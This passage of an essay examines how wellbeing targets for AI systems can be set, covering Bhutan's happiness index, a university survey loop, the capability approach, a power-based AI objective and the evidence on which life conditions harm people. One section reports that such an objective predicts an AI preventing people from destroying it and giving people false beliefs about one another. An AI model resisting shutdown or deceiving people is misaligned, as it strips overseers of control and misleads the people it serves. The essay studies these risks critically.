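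The nine domains have equal weight. Someone counts as happy if they reach the sufficiency level in at least 66 per cent of the weighted indicators. The designers didn't require 100 per cent because people differ, and a person can live well without, say, artisan skills. The index then combines two figures:

GNH = 1 − (share of people who are not yet happy × average share of indicators in which they fall short)

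In the 2022 survey of about 11,000 people, 48.1 per cent counted as happy. The other 51.9 per cent fell short in about 42.2 per cent of the weighted indicators on average, so the index was 1 − 0.519 × 0.422, or 0.781. In 2010, 40.9 per cent counted as happy and the index was 0.743.

With this formula, the index rises when a farmer who is not yet happy gets enough schooling or a better house, even if she is still below 66 per cent, whereas a plain headcount would not change.

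The 66 per cent rule has a serious drawback, however, because it can count someone who is ill, poor and alone as happy. A person who falls short on everything in health, living standards and community vitality can still reach the sufficiency level in the other six of the nine domains, which is 66.7 per cent. The formula also ignores the shortfalls of everyone who counts as happy. If a person goes from sufficiency in all nine domains to only six, the index doesn't change.

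A government official would probably notice if this happened to many people. An automated system that maximised the index would have no reason to prevent it, and might cause it if that freed up resources for people just below the line. The 66 per cent rule leaves people room to live differently, but it treats a person who has no interest in crafts the same as one who can't afford a doctor. A designer who used the index would have to add a rule that doing well in other areas can't make up for a shortfall in health or another basic need.

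The index is also updated slowly, with full surveys in 2010, 2015 and 2022. That may be often enough to review Bhutan's national plan, but not to steer software that changes every week.

### A university's survey loop

A much faster example comes from Delft University of Technology. In *My Wellness Check*, Lomas and van der Maden (2021) describe first inviting members of the public to report on their wellbeing twice a week during the COVID-19 pandemic. More than a thousand people signed up, and the researchers were soon reading accounts of suffering that they could do nothing to relieve. When they got the chance to survey their university's 25,000 students and 6,000 staff, they stressed from the start that the purpose was to guide the university's actions.

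The community helped write the survey. The team interviewed about 15 students and 7 staff, invited university leaders to suggest questions, and watched about 40 students complete a draft over video while commenting on it aloud. This produced questions the team hadn't found in any standard questionnaire, such as whether people had a decent place to work at home. The answers strongly predicted wellbeing, and the university paid for desks and ergonomic chairs.

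After each round, 20 to 40 people met to decide what to do with the results. They included student representatives, psychologists, deans and senior administrators. Each had read several hundred written answers beforehand, and they discussed which ideas were urgent and which were feasible. For example, many doctoral students who had started during the pandemic wrote that they missed chance meetings, so the university set up "PhD Speed Dating", which paired them at random for video calls.

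Lomas and van der Maden describe four feedback loops. Survey results informed the administration's policies, the researchers' changes to the survey, and what students and staff did for one another. Answering the questions could also prompt people to change something in their own lives. No single score defined success, but "normal" wellbeing was in effect the minimum. The team later compared the system to a thermostat, because the university put more effort into wellbeing when it was low and returned to "business as usual" once it was back in a normal range. The workshops dealt with needs and remedies, so the community had more influence over what the university measured and did than over what level of wellbeing was good enough.

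*A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* reports a June 2021 experiment in which the team compared My Wellness Check with two established questionnaires. They randomly assigned students to one of the three, and 1,719 students finished. All of them first rated their life satisfaction. The other answers predicted 75 per cent of the variation in those ratings among students who took My Wellness Check, compared with 51 per cent for a general questionnaire on mental wellbeing and 42 per cent for one designed for students. Students also found My Wellness Check more engaging and worthwhile, but more exhausting.

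The comparison was somewhat uneven because My Wellness Check covered a wider range of things, and its designers had already used earlier rounds to see which questions predicted life satisfaction. Predicting life satisfaction is also an odd test for a community-designed measure, because if a community cares about something else, the best questionnaire for that community may predict life satisfaction less well.

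The experiment also tested only the questionnaire. The team showed that letting a community help write the questions needn't make a survey less accurate, which was a real concern because so many people without training in survey design had influenced this one. They didn't evaluate the effects of the desks, the video calls or anything else the university did, and they don't claim that the loop raised wellbeing.

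### Members who disagree

A community has no single opinion, so someone has to speak for it. In Delft, 2,604 students completed the first survey, or about one in ten, and about one in fifteen completed the survey a year later. The students who didn't answer may have been busy or content, but some may have been too depressed to open the email. The workshops heard from even fewer people, and the researchers made the final choice of questions.

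Members can disagree even when everyone answers, so better turnout wouldn't remove the problem. In the student hall, a majority vote sets the quiet hour at ten and overrules forty people. Averaging everyone's preferred times gives about twelve minutes past eleven, which nobody asked for. An average happiness target has the same defect if half a community wants 60 and the other half wants 90.

The consequences are much worse when a state decides what its culture is. In the late 1980s, Bhutan's government required everyone to follow the dress and etiquette of the country's northern majority and removed Nepali from schools. Around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were forced out over the following years. Bhutan News Network's *Rights Groups Urge Nepal and Bhutan to Address Refugee Crisis* (2026) reports that in September 2026 two Bhutanese rights groups called on Nepal and Bhutan to resume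 talks about the refugees, and on Bhutan to release its remaining political prisoners.

The expulsions came well before the first national survey for the Gross National Happiness index, so the index didn't cause them. Its language indicator concerns people's mother tongue, so a Nepali speaker can reach the sufficiency level. But the culture domain also includes the traditional code of conduct, which was part of the original dispute, and a survey of residents can't include people who were driven out. Excluding dissenters will by itself make a community look more united, and may raise its score.

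Defenders of collective targets can reply that individual choice doesn't protect dissenters either when the good is shared, since someone will always lose the argument over the hall's quiet hour. That is true, but it justifies overruling people only about things they have to share. People in the hall don't have to share a bedtime, so the argument doesn't support software that dims everyone's phone at ten because the majority wants to sleep.

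### Many centres of oversight

Laukkonen and colleagues propose a way to let communities set targets without giving any one authority the final say. They want AI to have many legitimate centres of oversight, which they call a "polycentric" arrangement. In the student hall, this would be like opening a second building. If one building is quiet from ten at night and the other from one in the morning, all hundred residents can have what they want.

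If one company trains a single AI model with one set of values, every community that adapts it starts from those values. Laukkonen and colleagues would prefer several models. Intermediary organisations would adapt these for particular groups, and communities could then customise them further. They expect most experiments with this approach to use models whose weights anyone can download. Companies that keep their models closed would need to offer much better tools for adapting them. They contrast this approach with China, where the law requires generative AI to follow "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party.

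They also want the rules to be public and open to revision. In one early example, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked roughly a thousand demographically representative people to draft principles for a chatbot. A model trained on these principles showed less social bias than before and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI has also surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its rules where respondents disagreed with them. The company made the final decisions, however, and rejected some proposals it considered too risky, including one to allow custom political content.

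Both projects produced general rules for how a chatbot behaves, and neither set wellbeing targets. They show that large groups can help write rules for an AI system, but not that communities can agree on how much health or companionship is enough.

Having many centres helps dissenters most when they can move between them. An adult who dislikes the values in a church's chatbot can use another one. A fourteen-year-old whose parents and school have both chosen it may have no alternative, and a patient who dislikes a hospital's wellbeing software usually can't change hospitals to avoid it. Opening a second hall also costs money, so a small minority may never get one.

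Laukkonen and colleagues address part of this problem by asking that AI systems rest on values that at least don't rule out liberty and pluralism. They acknowledge that some traditions put collective stability or the authority of institutions ahead of personal freedom, and that no set of values has everyone's agreement. Their position isn't neutral, and they say that designers can't avoid making a moral choice when values are fundamentally opposed. Without such a limit, a system of many centres could consist of many small authorities, each with complete control over its own members.

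They leave open who should decide what counts as flourishing when individuals, communities, companies and governments disagree. A workable division would let a community set common rules for what its members have to share, and default settings for everything else, which each member could change without asking permission. The fourteen-year-old would also need someone outside her family and school to complain to, who has the power to change what the chatbot does.

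## Protecting people's ability to pursue their own goals

A wellbeing target usually has to specify how people's lives should turn out, whether a user, a community or a company sets it. A designer can avoid much of this by targeting opportunity instead. The system then tries to protect or widen the options people have, and leaves them to choose among those options. The main theory behind this position is the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen developed from around 1980.

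### Fasting and starving

Suppose a health app records that two people have eaten almost nothing for three days. One is fasting for religious reasons and has a full fridge, while the other can't afford food. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* uses the contrast between fasting and starving to explain why Sen considers both functionings and capabilities. Functionings are what a person does or is, such as being well nourished. Capabilities are the functionings a person could achieve if they chose to. The two people may be equally undernourished, but only the one who is fasting has the capability to be well nourished.

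Suppose one person using an app is fasting by choice and another is hungry because they can't get food. If the app's target is nourishment, interrupting the fast would help meet it. If the target is instead the ability to be nourished, the app can leave the first person alone and help the second find food.

Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, pointed out that standard economics values a set of options only by the one a person picks. If every other option disappeared, the person would count as just as well off. On that view, emptying a fasting person's fridge wouldn't harm them, even though they could no longer choose to stop fasting.

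People also have goals besides their own wellbeing. In his 1985 lectures *The Standard of Living*, Sen gives the example of someone who makes great personal sacrifices to fight successfully for a cause. This person achieves a great deal but is not better off. A system that promotes only wellbeing has no reason to help this person, but one that protects people's ability to pursue their goals does.

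Opportunity is hard to measure, partly because it depends on more than what people own. Two people may have identical bicycles, but if one is disabled, the other may be able to travel much farther. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses the term "conversion factors" for the conditions that determine whether someone can turn a resource into a functioning.

Data also contain little about options that people don't take. Sen sometimes inferred people's opportunities from their achievements when nearly everyone would take the option. In 1984, income per head was $2,340 in South Africa and $360 in Sri Lanka, but life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. Since most people who can live longer do so, the lower figure is good evidence that South Africans lacked the opportunity to live longer. This method doesn't work for fasting, so the app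 would have to ask users whether they could have eaten.

### Nussbaum's list

Sen never fixed a list of capabilities, because he wanted societies to choose theirs through public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who worked with him in the 1980s, proposed ten that every society should secure for its members:

| Central capability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age |
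| Bodily health | Good health, food and shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Moving freely, safety from violence, choice about sex and children |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, free expression, religious practice |
| Emotions | Loving and grieving, without overwhelming fear |
| Practical reason | Forming and questioning one's own idea of a good life |
| Affiliation | Living with others and being treated as an equal |
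| Other species | Living in contact with animals and nature |
| Play | Laughter and recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Political participation, property and work |

Each capability has a minimum threshold, and Nussbaum leaves each country to set the exact level. The thresholds are non-compensatory, so a society that lets someone fall below any of them has failed that person, however well it does on the other nine capabilities. They apply to what people can do rather than what they actually do. The touring musician who misses Bhutan's sufficiency level for sleep wouldn't fall short here if she could choose to sleep longer.

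Nussbaum makes an exception for children. A state may require them to attend school, because they need an education now to have real choices as adults.

Nussbaum's list of capabilities already contains a view of the good life. Someone who doesn't care about animals, for example, may wonder why contact with them is on it. Nussbaum replies that the list is open to revision, and that people of different religions can accept it as a basis for politics without agreeing on much else. Such agreement is plausible for health and bodily integrity, but less so for play.

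### Measuring power without knowing people's goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, turn the capability approach into an objective for AI systems. Their August paper defines a goal as any condition of the world that a person might want. A person's power is:

I = log₂ Σ_g (C_g)^ζ

Here *C_g* is the person's chance of attaining goal *g*, reduced a little for any delay, and the sum covers all possible goals. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain and without delay has log₂ *k* bits of power, so two goals give one bit and eight give three.

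The exponent gives reliable options more weight. If someone has four possible goals and a 50 per cent chance of attaining whichever one they pursue, the sum is 4 × 0.5², or 1, and their power is 0 bits. If they instead had two possible goals and were certain to attain whichever one they pursued, the sum would be 2 and their power would be 1 bit.

To use this formula, the system needs to predict, for each goal a person might have, what they would do and what would result. It doesn't need to know which goal they have. Unlocking a library helps a student whether they want a book or a quiet desk, so the system can unlock it without knowing which. Heitzig and Potham consider this an advantage because people's goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

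The formula also allows for human error. Suppose a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. If the system obeys at once, *C* is about 0.89 for each goal. If it asks for confirmation once, *C* rises to about 0.96. Asking a second time lowers *C* slightly, so the system asks once and then obeys.

People also make more mistakes when they have more options, so the system limits the size of a menu, but the limit is fairly loose. When ζ is 2 and the formula gives ten as the best number of options, the person will pick the one they want only about 55 per cent of the time. A designer who considers that too low would need a larger exponent.

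Other predicted behaviour is more worrying, and shows that an objective based on opportunity can still lead to deception and paternalism. The system would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently remove its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them achieve their goals. It would withhold the means of self-harm from people it expected to use them, because serious harm reduces their later power.

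### Dividing power among several people

When a system affects several people, Heitzig and Potham combine their power as follows:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h)

Here *I_h* is the power of person *h*, and a larger ξ gives more priority to those with little power. The August paper allows any ξ above 0. With ξ = 1, a person who can attain *k* goals for certain adds 1/*k* to the sum, and the system tries to make the sum small. The table starts with one person who can attain 8 goals and another who can attain 2.

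| Goals each person can attain | Sum | Aggregate power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| 16 and 2 | 0.563 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 and 2 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 8 and 3 | 0.458 | 1.13 |
| 8 and 4 | 0.375 | 1.42 |

Doubling either person's goals gives that person one more bit, but the aggregate rises by only 0.15 if the richer person benefits, compared with 0.74 if the poorer one does. One extra goal for the poorer person raises the aggregate more than a million extra goals for the richer one would.

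*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options, though this isn't quite a floor. With that value, taking away one person's last choice can't be justified by giving more options to one other person who already has at least two, but it can be justified by giving more to two others. For example, if three people have two goals each, the aggregate rises when one of them drops to a single goal and the other two go up to eight.

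If everyone starts with two goals, protecting one resident of a hundred-person student hall from the other 99 would require a ξ of about 6.6. A designer could also add a minimum level of power directly, which wouldn't depend on the number of people.

As with average life satisfaction, the system has to keep counting people who die, because dropping the poorer person from the first row would raise the aggregate from 0.68 to 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems in very large settings.

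### Tests so far

The August paper is theoretical and leaves empirical tests to a planned companion paper. The 2025 version includes one small test, in which a simulated robot shared a grid with a simulated person behind a locked door. Nobody told the robot where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple setting. The test included only one person, so it couldn't show how the system divides power among several people.

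Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) show why that matters in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They used a related measure of empowerment, based on how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Their simulated assistant moved boxes around a small grid to empower one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, it reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what it could do. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal reduced the bystander's influence in 49 to 96 per cent of layouts. The 96 per cent figure came from a version that could freeze the bystander.

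Yang and colleagues then gave the bystander's empowerment equal weight in the objective. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user attained fewer goals. A system that serves one person therefore needs to take into account everyone it affects, and its user should expect to achieve less.

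Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested a similar idea with programmers. They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. The 18 participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78 per cent of the time, and accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often. It also made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, so participants may simply have liked being interrupted less. The study is encouraging for assistant design, but it didn't measure whether anyone had more opportunities in life.

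### Trivial options

Heitzig and Potham deliberately define power by how attainable a person's goals are, regardless of which goals they are. Suppose one student can choose from eight desserts but only one degree course, while another can choose between two courses but gets no choice of dessert. If these are their only possible goals, the first student has three bits of power and the second has one, though most people would rather be the second.

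They can reply that important choices usually open up many others. A degree leads to different jobs, cities and friends, while a dessert leads to very little, so a system that looks years ahead would give the second student far more power. It would protect health, money and freedom of movement for the same reason. This is a good reply if the system can predict that far ahead, but many apps can't.

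Heitzig and Potham also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them. That would reduce the influence of goals nobody wants, but a goal's popularity is weak evidence of its worth. For example, the system could give almost no weight to whether members of a small religion can practise it.

### Loneliness and pain

A person with many options may still be lonely or in pain. Those who favor protecting opportunity can reply that pain and loneliness usually limit what people can do, so a system that protects opportunity will often relieve both. For example, someone with severe depression may have friends, money and free time but be unable to make use of them. Heitzig and Potham would count this person as having little power, because they measure what people would actually attain.

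This approach doesn't cover suffering that leaves people's abilities intact. If one woman is always in pain and another never is, but they can achieve the same number of goals, the formula assigns them the same power. Nussbaum's list accounts for loneliness better because it includes affiliation, but someone can have every opportunity for friendship and still feel lonely.

Clark, in *Sen’s Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, drew on a survey of how ordinary South Africans see a good life. He found that capabilities overlap with happiness and resources more than Sen implies. A designer can accept this and still give opportunity priority, but should add separate minimum standards for pain and loneliness. The system could offer help to anyone who falls below them, and that person could refuse it.

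### Choosing the possible goals

Someone still has to write the list of possible goals, and this can bring back the view of the good life that the objective was meant to avoid. Sen made the same point about functionings, the things a person could do or be. The list of functionings may be infinite, so choosing the valuable ones is already a value judgement.

How designers divide up goals matters as much as which goals they include. Suppose a student could become either a doctor or a teacher, which gives her one bit of power. If the designers split teaching into seven subjects, she has eight goals and three bits, although nothing in her life has changed. If she was the person with less power in the table, she no longer has priority for help.

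Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the goal set can be misspecified or manipulated, and propose instead treating every state in the system's model of the world as a possible goal. But someone still decides how much detail the model contains, and a model that records which subject a teacher teaches would have the same effect.

Sen's approach to weighting offers a partial solution. He thought evaluators could often agree on a range of weights without agreeing on exact ones, and rely only on comparisons that hold across the whole range. A designer can do the same with several reasonable lists of goals. If one student can do everything another can and more, she has at least as much opportunity on every list. Where the lists differ on who has less, the formula can't determine who should get help first, so the designer should ask the people affected which opportunities matter to them.

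## Which life conditions harm people almost everywhere

A designer who sets minimum levels of wellbeing needs to know which life conditions those levels should cover. The best candidates are conditions that harm nearly everyone, whatever their culture or idea of a good life.

### Four tests for a reliable harm

A condition is a reliable harm if it passes tests of size, causation, replication and indifference:

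- Size: people in the condition are at least 0.2 standard deviations worse off on average. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and about two thirds of people are within one of the average if scores follow a bell curve. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.
- Causation: the condition makes people worse off. It doesn't just tend to occur alongside something else that does, such as poor health.
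- Replication: the effect appears in many countries, including poor ones.
- Indifference: the condition harms even people who say that they don't care about what they are missing.

The bar of 0.2 is a judgement, but a small effect on many people over many years is worth preventing. Replication matters because researchers have studied wellbeing mostly in rich Western countries. *Cohort update*, a 2026 paper on the Global Flourishing Study, gives this as a reason for that large international survey.

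The indifference test is the hardest to pass, and it matters most for floors. If a lack of friends harms only people who want friends, a system can ask users what they want. A floor for everyone is easier to justify if people who don't want friends are also worse off without them.

### Need frustration

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships. Autonomy here means acting willingly, so a daughter who gladly takes her parents' career advice is still autonomous. Need frustration is the active thwarting of these needs, as when parents force a career on her, a teacher convinces her she is a failure, or her classmates shut her out. According to a rival view, people learn what to need from their culture, so they suffer only when they lack something they have learned to value.

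*Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) compared these views using 1,051 university students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. The students rated statements such as "I feel forced to do many things I wouldn't choose to do". The researchers dropped statements that worked differently in one of the countries. For example, the Chinese translation of having "a real say" may have suggested independence instead of willingness. They used half the sample to build the questionnaire and the other half to test the theory.

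Students whose needs were one standard deviation more frustrated had about 0.6 standard deviations more depressive symptoms, after adjustment for need satisfaction, income, age, gender, and satisfaction with health and finances. Frustration of each need was separately associated with more symptoms. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries, but this half of the sample included fewer than 150 students from each country, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

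The true effect is probably smaller than 0.6. A statement such as "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make" could easily appear in a depression questionnaire, so part of the link may come from measuring the same feeling twice. Need frustration and need satisfaction were also strongly negatively correlated (−0.84), which makes it hard to separate the effect of having needs actively thwarted from the effect of low need satisfaction.

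Chen and colleagues asked students how much they wanted changes that would better meet each need. Students who wanted these changes less seemed to suffer just as much when their needs were frustrated. In an earlier study of nearly 700 Belgian and Chinese students, the benefits of having a need met didn't depend on how important students said it was.

These results are weaker evidence about the hermit than they look. In the earlier study, average importance ratings were between 3.9 and 4.7 out of 5, so few students can have been indifferent, and the study didn't measure frustration. In the larger study, students with more frustrated needs tended to want more change, so those who wanted little change may just have been doing well. One statement describes feeling excluded "from the group I want to belong to", which can't be true of someone who doesn't want to belong.

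Chen and colleagues also cite research finding that people who avoid close relationships and call them unimportant still benefit from feeling accepted. Other researchers inferred people's motives indirectly and found that those with weaker motives gained less from having their needs met, but still gained. People who care somewhat less about a need seem to suffer when others thwart it, but nobody has shown this for people who don't care at all.

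Causation is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues surveyed each student only once, and depression could make ordinary demands feel like pressure. For *The Portuguese Validation of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale*, Cordeiro, Paixão and colleagues (2016) followed Portuguese pupils in their last year of school. Need satisfaction and frustration predicted later wellbeing and ill-being even after the researchers adjusted for how pupils were doing at the start. This makes it less likely that depression explains the whole link, but something else, such as trouble at home, could still cause both need frustration and ill-being.

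*Basic psychological needs satisfaction* (2025) calls the questionnaire arguably the most widely used measure of these needs. A 2018 meta-analysis by Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, which pooled the results of many studies, found similar links between autonomy and wellbeing in the United States and East Asia. Another, by Slemp and colleagues in 2024, linked support for these needs from people such as teachers and managers to better wellbeing. Most of the pooled studies were correlational, so they are stronger evidence that the links replicate than that they are causal.

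The broadest evidence on needs comes from Louis Tay and Ed Diener, who in 2011 analysed answers from about 61,000 people in 123 countries. The questions covered food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. People whose needs were met did better in every region of the world. Food and shelter mattered most for how people rated their lives, while social support and respect mattered most for positive feelings. Chen and colleagues object that the questions didn't closely match self-determination theory, and that Tay and Diener didn't check whether the questions meant the same thing in each country. The study also measured unmet needs rather than frustrated ones.

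### Childhood abuse and neglect

Abused children grow up with more mental health problems on average, but abuse is also more common in families with poverty or a history of mental illness. Researchers can't randomly assign children to abuse, so they look for comparisons that come close to an experiment. For example, they study pairs of identical twins in which only one twin was abused, because the twins share their genes and most of their upbringing.

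*Childhood maltreatment and mental health problems* (Baldwin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 34 studies that adjusted for other causes, with 54,646 participants in total. People who had suffered abuse or neglect as children had more mental health problems than those who had not, by 0.56 standard deviations before the adjustment and 0.31 after it. Almost half of the original link therefore seems to come from genes, poverty and other risks that maltreated children also tend to face.

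The remaining effect is small by conventional standards but fairly secure. It was similar in twin studies, sibling comparisons and studies that followed the same people over time, which have different weaknesses. It was also similar whether researchers recorded the abuse during childhood or adults recalled it later, so biased recall among unhappy adults doesn't explain it. The effect appeared for depression, anxiety, psychosis, drug abuse and several other problems.

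Emotional abuse and neglect in Romanian orphanages had larger effects than several other kinds of maltreatment. But only three studies measured emotional abuse, which often occurs alongside other kinds of maltreatment, and the orphanages were an extreme case.

Most of these studies come from rich countries, so other evidence is needed to know whether their findings replicate elsewhere. *Sequelae of child maltreatment* (Coughlan, Duschinsky and colleagues, 2026) brings together 148 meta-analyses on maltreatment and mental health, but these can't establish causation if the underlying studies don't separate abuse from the rest of a child's circumstances.

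The best evidence on replication is in VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), *The Global Flourishing Study*. They surveyed 202,898 adults in 22 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania. Each person described their childhood and answered twelve questions about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The researchers averaged the twelve answers into an index from 0 to 10.

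Adults who remembered abuse scored 0.34 points lower, after adjustment for childhood health, family finances, relationships with parents and several other circumstances. This is just above the bar of 0.2 standard deviations. VanderWeele and colleagues estimate that the loss was more than 0.1 points in every country except Israel, where the survey didn't ask about abuse.

VanderWeele and colleagues also calculated that an unmeasured cause could explain the whole link only if it raised the risk of abuse and the risk of low flourishing by about 74 per cent each, beyond the factors they had already adjusted for. Inherited risk of mental illness might be such a cause, but the twin studies largely rule out this explanation. The two kinds of research are therefore more convincing together than either is alone.

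Neither project tested indifference directly, and few people would say they don't mind their children being abused. Someone might still believe that harsh beatings never harmed them. Baldwin and colleagues included corporal punishment among the forms of maltreatment, but they didn't separate people by what they thought of it.

### Loneliness, isolation and exclusion

A World Health Organization (WHO) commission has identified loneliness as a major health problem. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) reports that loneliness affects one person in six and is linked to more than 871,000 deaths a year.

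The number of deaths caused by loneliness is less certain than the link between loneliness and early death. Estimates of that number combine how many people are lonely with their extra risk of dying, and assume that loneliness causes the extra risk. But illness can both raise the risk of dying and keep people at home, where they become lonely. In 2015, Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues pooled 70 studies, mostly from rich countries, and found a 26 per cent higher risk of early death among lonely people and 29 per cent among isolated ones. However, a 2024 study of British adults used genetic differences to check 26 diseases that are more common among lonely people, and found no sign that loneliness caused 20 of them.

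The case that loneliness lowers wellbeing is simpler. *Every hour, 100 people die of loneliness-related causes* (2025), from the Brazilian health foundation Fiocruz, gives the WHO definition of loneliness as a distressing feeling caused by a gap between the relationships people want and those they have. Distress is bad for people on almost any theory of wellbeing, even if it never makes them ill.

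But this definition causes a problem for the indifference test. *Loneliness around the world* (Leblang and Wesselbaum, 2026) also describes loneliness as a gap between desired and actual connection. People who don't care about company have no such gap, so loneliness can't harm them. Designers need to know whether *isolation*, an objective lack of social ties, harms people who are content with it, but studies of isolation and early death rarely separate contented people from the rest. A limit on loneliness is therefore easier to defend than a minimum number of friends.

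Experiments on exclusion come closer to passing the indifference test. In the best-known design, Cyberball, a participant plays an online ball-tossing game with two other players, usually controlled by a computer. After a few throws, the others stop passing them the ball. Chris Hartgerink and colleagues pooled 120 of these experiments in 2015, with nearly 12,000 participants. Immediately after the game, excluded people reported much less belonging, self-esteem, control and sense of meaning, with an effect of more than 1.4 standard deviations.

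Exclusion hurts even when people have good reason not to care. Australian students playing a ball-tossing game felt bad when the other players ignored them, even though they thought those players belonged to the Ku Klux Klan, a group they despised. In another version of the game, participants lost money each time they received the ball, and they still felt worse when nobody threw it to them.

Because experimenters randomly choose whom to exclude, these studies are excellent evidence of causation. But most participants were students in Western countries, and they reported their feelings within minutes of a trivial game. Evidence about long-term exclusion is weaker. In the Global Flourishing Study, adults who had felt like outsiders as children scored 0.26 points lower, or about 0.17 standard deviations. The link appeared in nearly every country, but it relies on people's memories and is slightly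 below the size threshold.

### Violence

Violence passes the causation test more easily than most conditions because no statistical model is needed to show that it injures and kills people. Its mental effects are harder to separate from those of other circumstances. In a WHO study of about 24,000 women in ten countries, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Peru and Tanzania, women whose partners had been violent had almost three times the odds of having had suicidal thoughts. The researchers asked about both at the same time. Later reviews of studies that followed women over time found that violence and depression each predicted the other, so some of the link probably runs from depression to violence.

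A woman who believes that her husband has a right to hit her still gets injured, so the physical harm clearly passes the indifference test. It's less clear whether she also suffers the same mental harm as a woman who rejects that belief, but the injury alone is serious enough for a designer to set a floor.

### Chronic pain and mental illness

Pain researchers define pain as an unpleasant experience, so on a hedonist view it lowers wellbeing by definition. It may also prevent people from working, sleeping or seeing friends. The best evidence of these wider effects comes from trials of treatments that relieve pain. In 2024, Danish researchers randomly assigned 109 people with severe hip arthritis to surgery or exercise. After six months, the surgery group had improved by about 16 points on a 48-point scale of pain and everyday movement, compared with about 5 for the exercise group. The gap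 is too large to dismiss, although it may be exaggerated because everyone knew which treatment they had received.

Mental illness clearly has a large effect on wellbeing, but part of the measured effect comes from how depression is assessed. Depression questionnaires include questions about sadness and pleasure, so a high score already implies low wellbeing. Sarah Flèche and Richard Layard reduced this problem by using diagnoses and treatment records where they could. They found that mental illness explained more of the misery among the least satisfied people in the United States, Australia, Britain and Germany than poverty or unemployment did.

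These are all rich countries, but treatment has also had large effects in trials elsewhere. In 2003, Paul Bolton and colleagues reported a trial of group therapy in 30 Ugandan villages. Before it began, about nine in ten participants met the criteria for major depression. Afterwards, 6.5 per cent of those offered therapy still did, compared with 54.7 per cent of the others. The fall in the second group shows that many people recover without therapy, so comparing patients only before and after treatment would have greatly exaggerated the benefit.

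The indifference test is a reason to focus on distress and loss of function instead of diagnosis. A depressed man who says he deserves to feel terrible is still suffering. A woman who hears a comforting voice but works and sees her friends as usual may meet the criteria for a diagnosis without being harmed. A system that tried to remove the voice because it is a symptom would be enforcing a view of what is normal.

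### Sleep loss

Researchers can run experiments on sleep loss because people will agree to stay awake in a laboratory. In 2024, Cara Palmer and colleagues pooled 154 sleep-loss experiments with 5,717 participants. Losing sleep reduced positive mood by 0.27 to 1.14 standard deviations, depending on how the experimenters restricted sleep, and raised anxiety by about 0.6 standard deviations.

People also seem to be bad at noticing some of the harm. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, adults who spent only six hours a night in bed for two weeks did steadily worse on tests of attention. By the end, they did as badly as people who had missed a whole night of sleep or more, but they rated themselves only slightly sleepy. The touring musician who feels fine on six hours may be wrong about how alert she is. Or she may need less sleep than the participants, who normally slept about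 eight hours.

Evidence from poorer countries is less consistent. In Chennai, India, Pedro Bessone and colleagues randomly chose low-income adults, who slept about five and a half hours a night, to get help sleeping longer. They gained 27 minutes a night, but their wellbeing, thinking and productivity didn't detectably improve. Short afternoon naps at work did improve wellbeing. The participants spent about eight hours in bed but woke often because of heat, noise and discomfort, so an extra half hour of poor sleep may have helped little.

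Severe sleep loss reliably harms people in the short term, but the Chennai results are a serious objection to a universal target of seven or eight hours. An app that pushed users towards eight hours in bed could meet its target without making anyone feel better.

### Poverty

Researchers can use cash transfers to test directly whether poverty causes low wellbeing, because organisations can randomly choose who gets the money first. In 2022, Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen pooled 45 studies from low- and middle-income countries, most of them randomised. An average of about two years after the transfers began, recipients' subjective wellbeing was 0.13 standard deviations higher and their mental health was 0.07 standard deviations better.

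Both figures are below the size threshold. But a cash transfer usually reduces poverty without ending it, so the full effect of being poor is probably larger. It is hard to say how much larger, because the first few hundred dollars may help more than the next few hundred.

Cash transfers also tend to increase happiness more among poorer people. In a 2022 paper, Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn reported an experiment that gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries. Participants in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya gained about three times as much happiness as those in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a separate trial in the United States, low-income adults who received $1,000 a month for three years had less stress in the first year, but the improvement didn't last.

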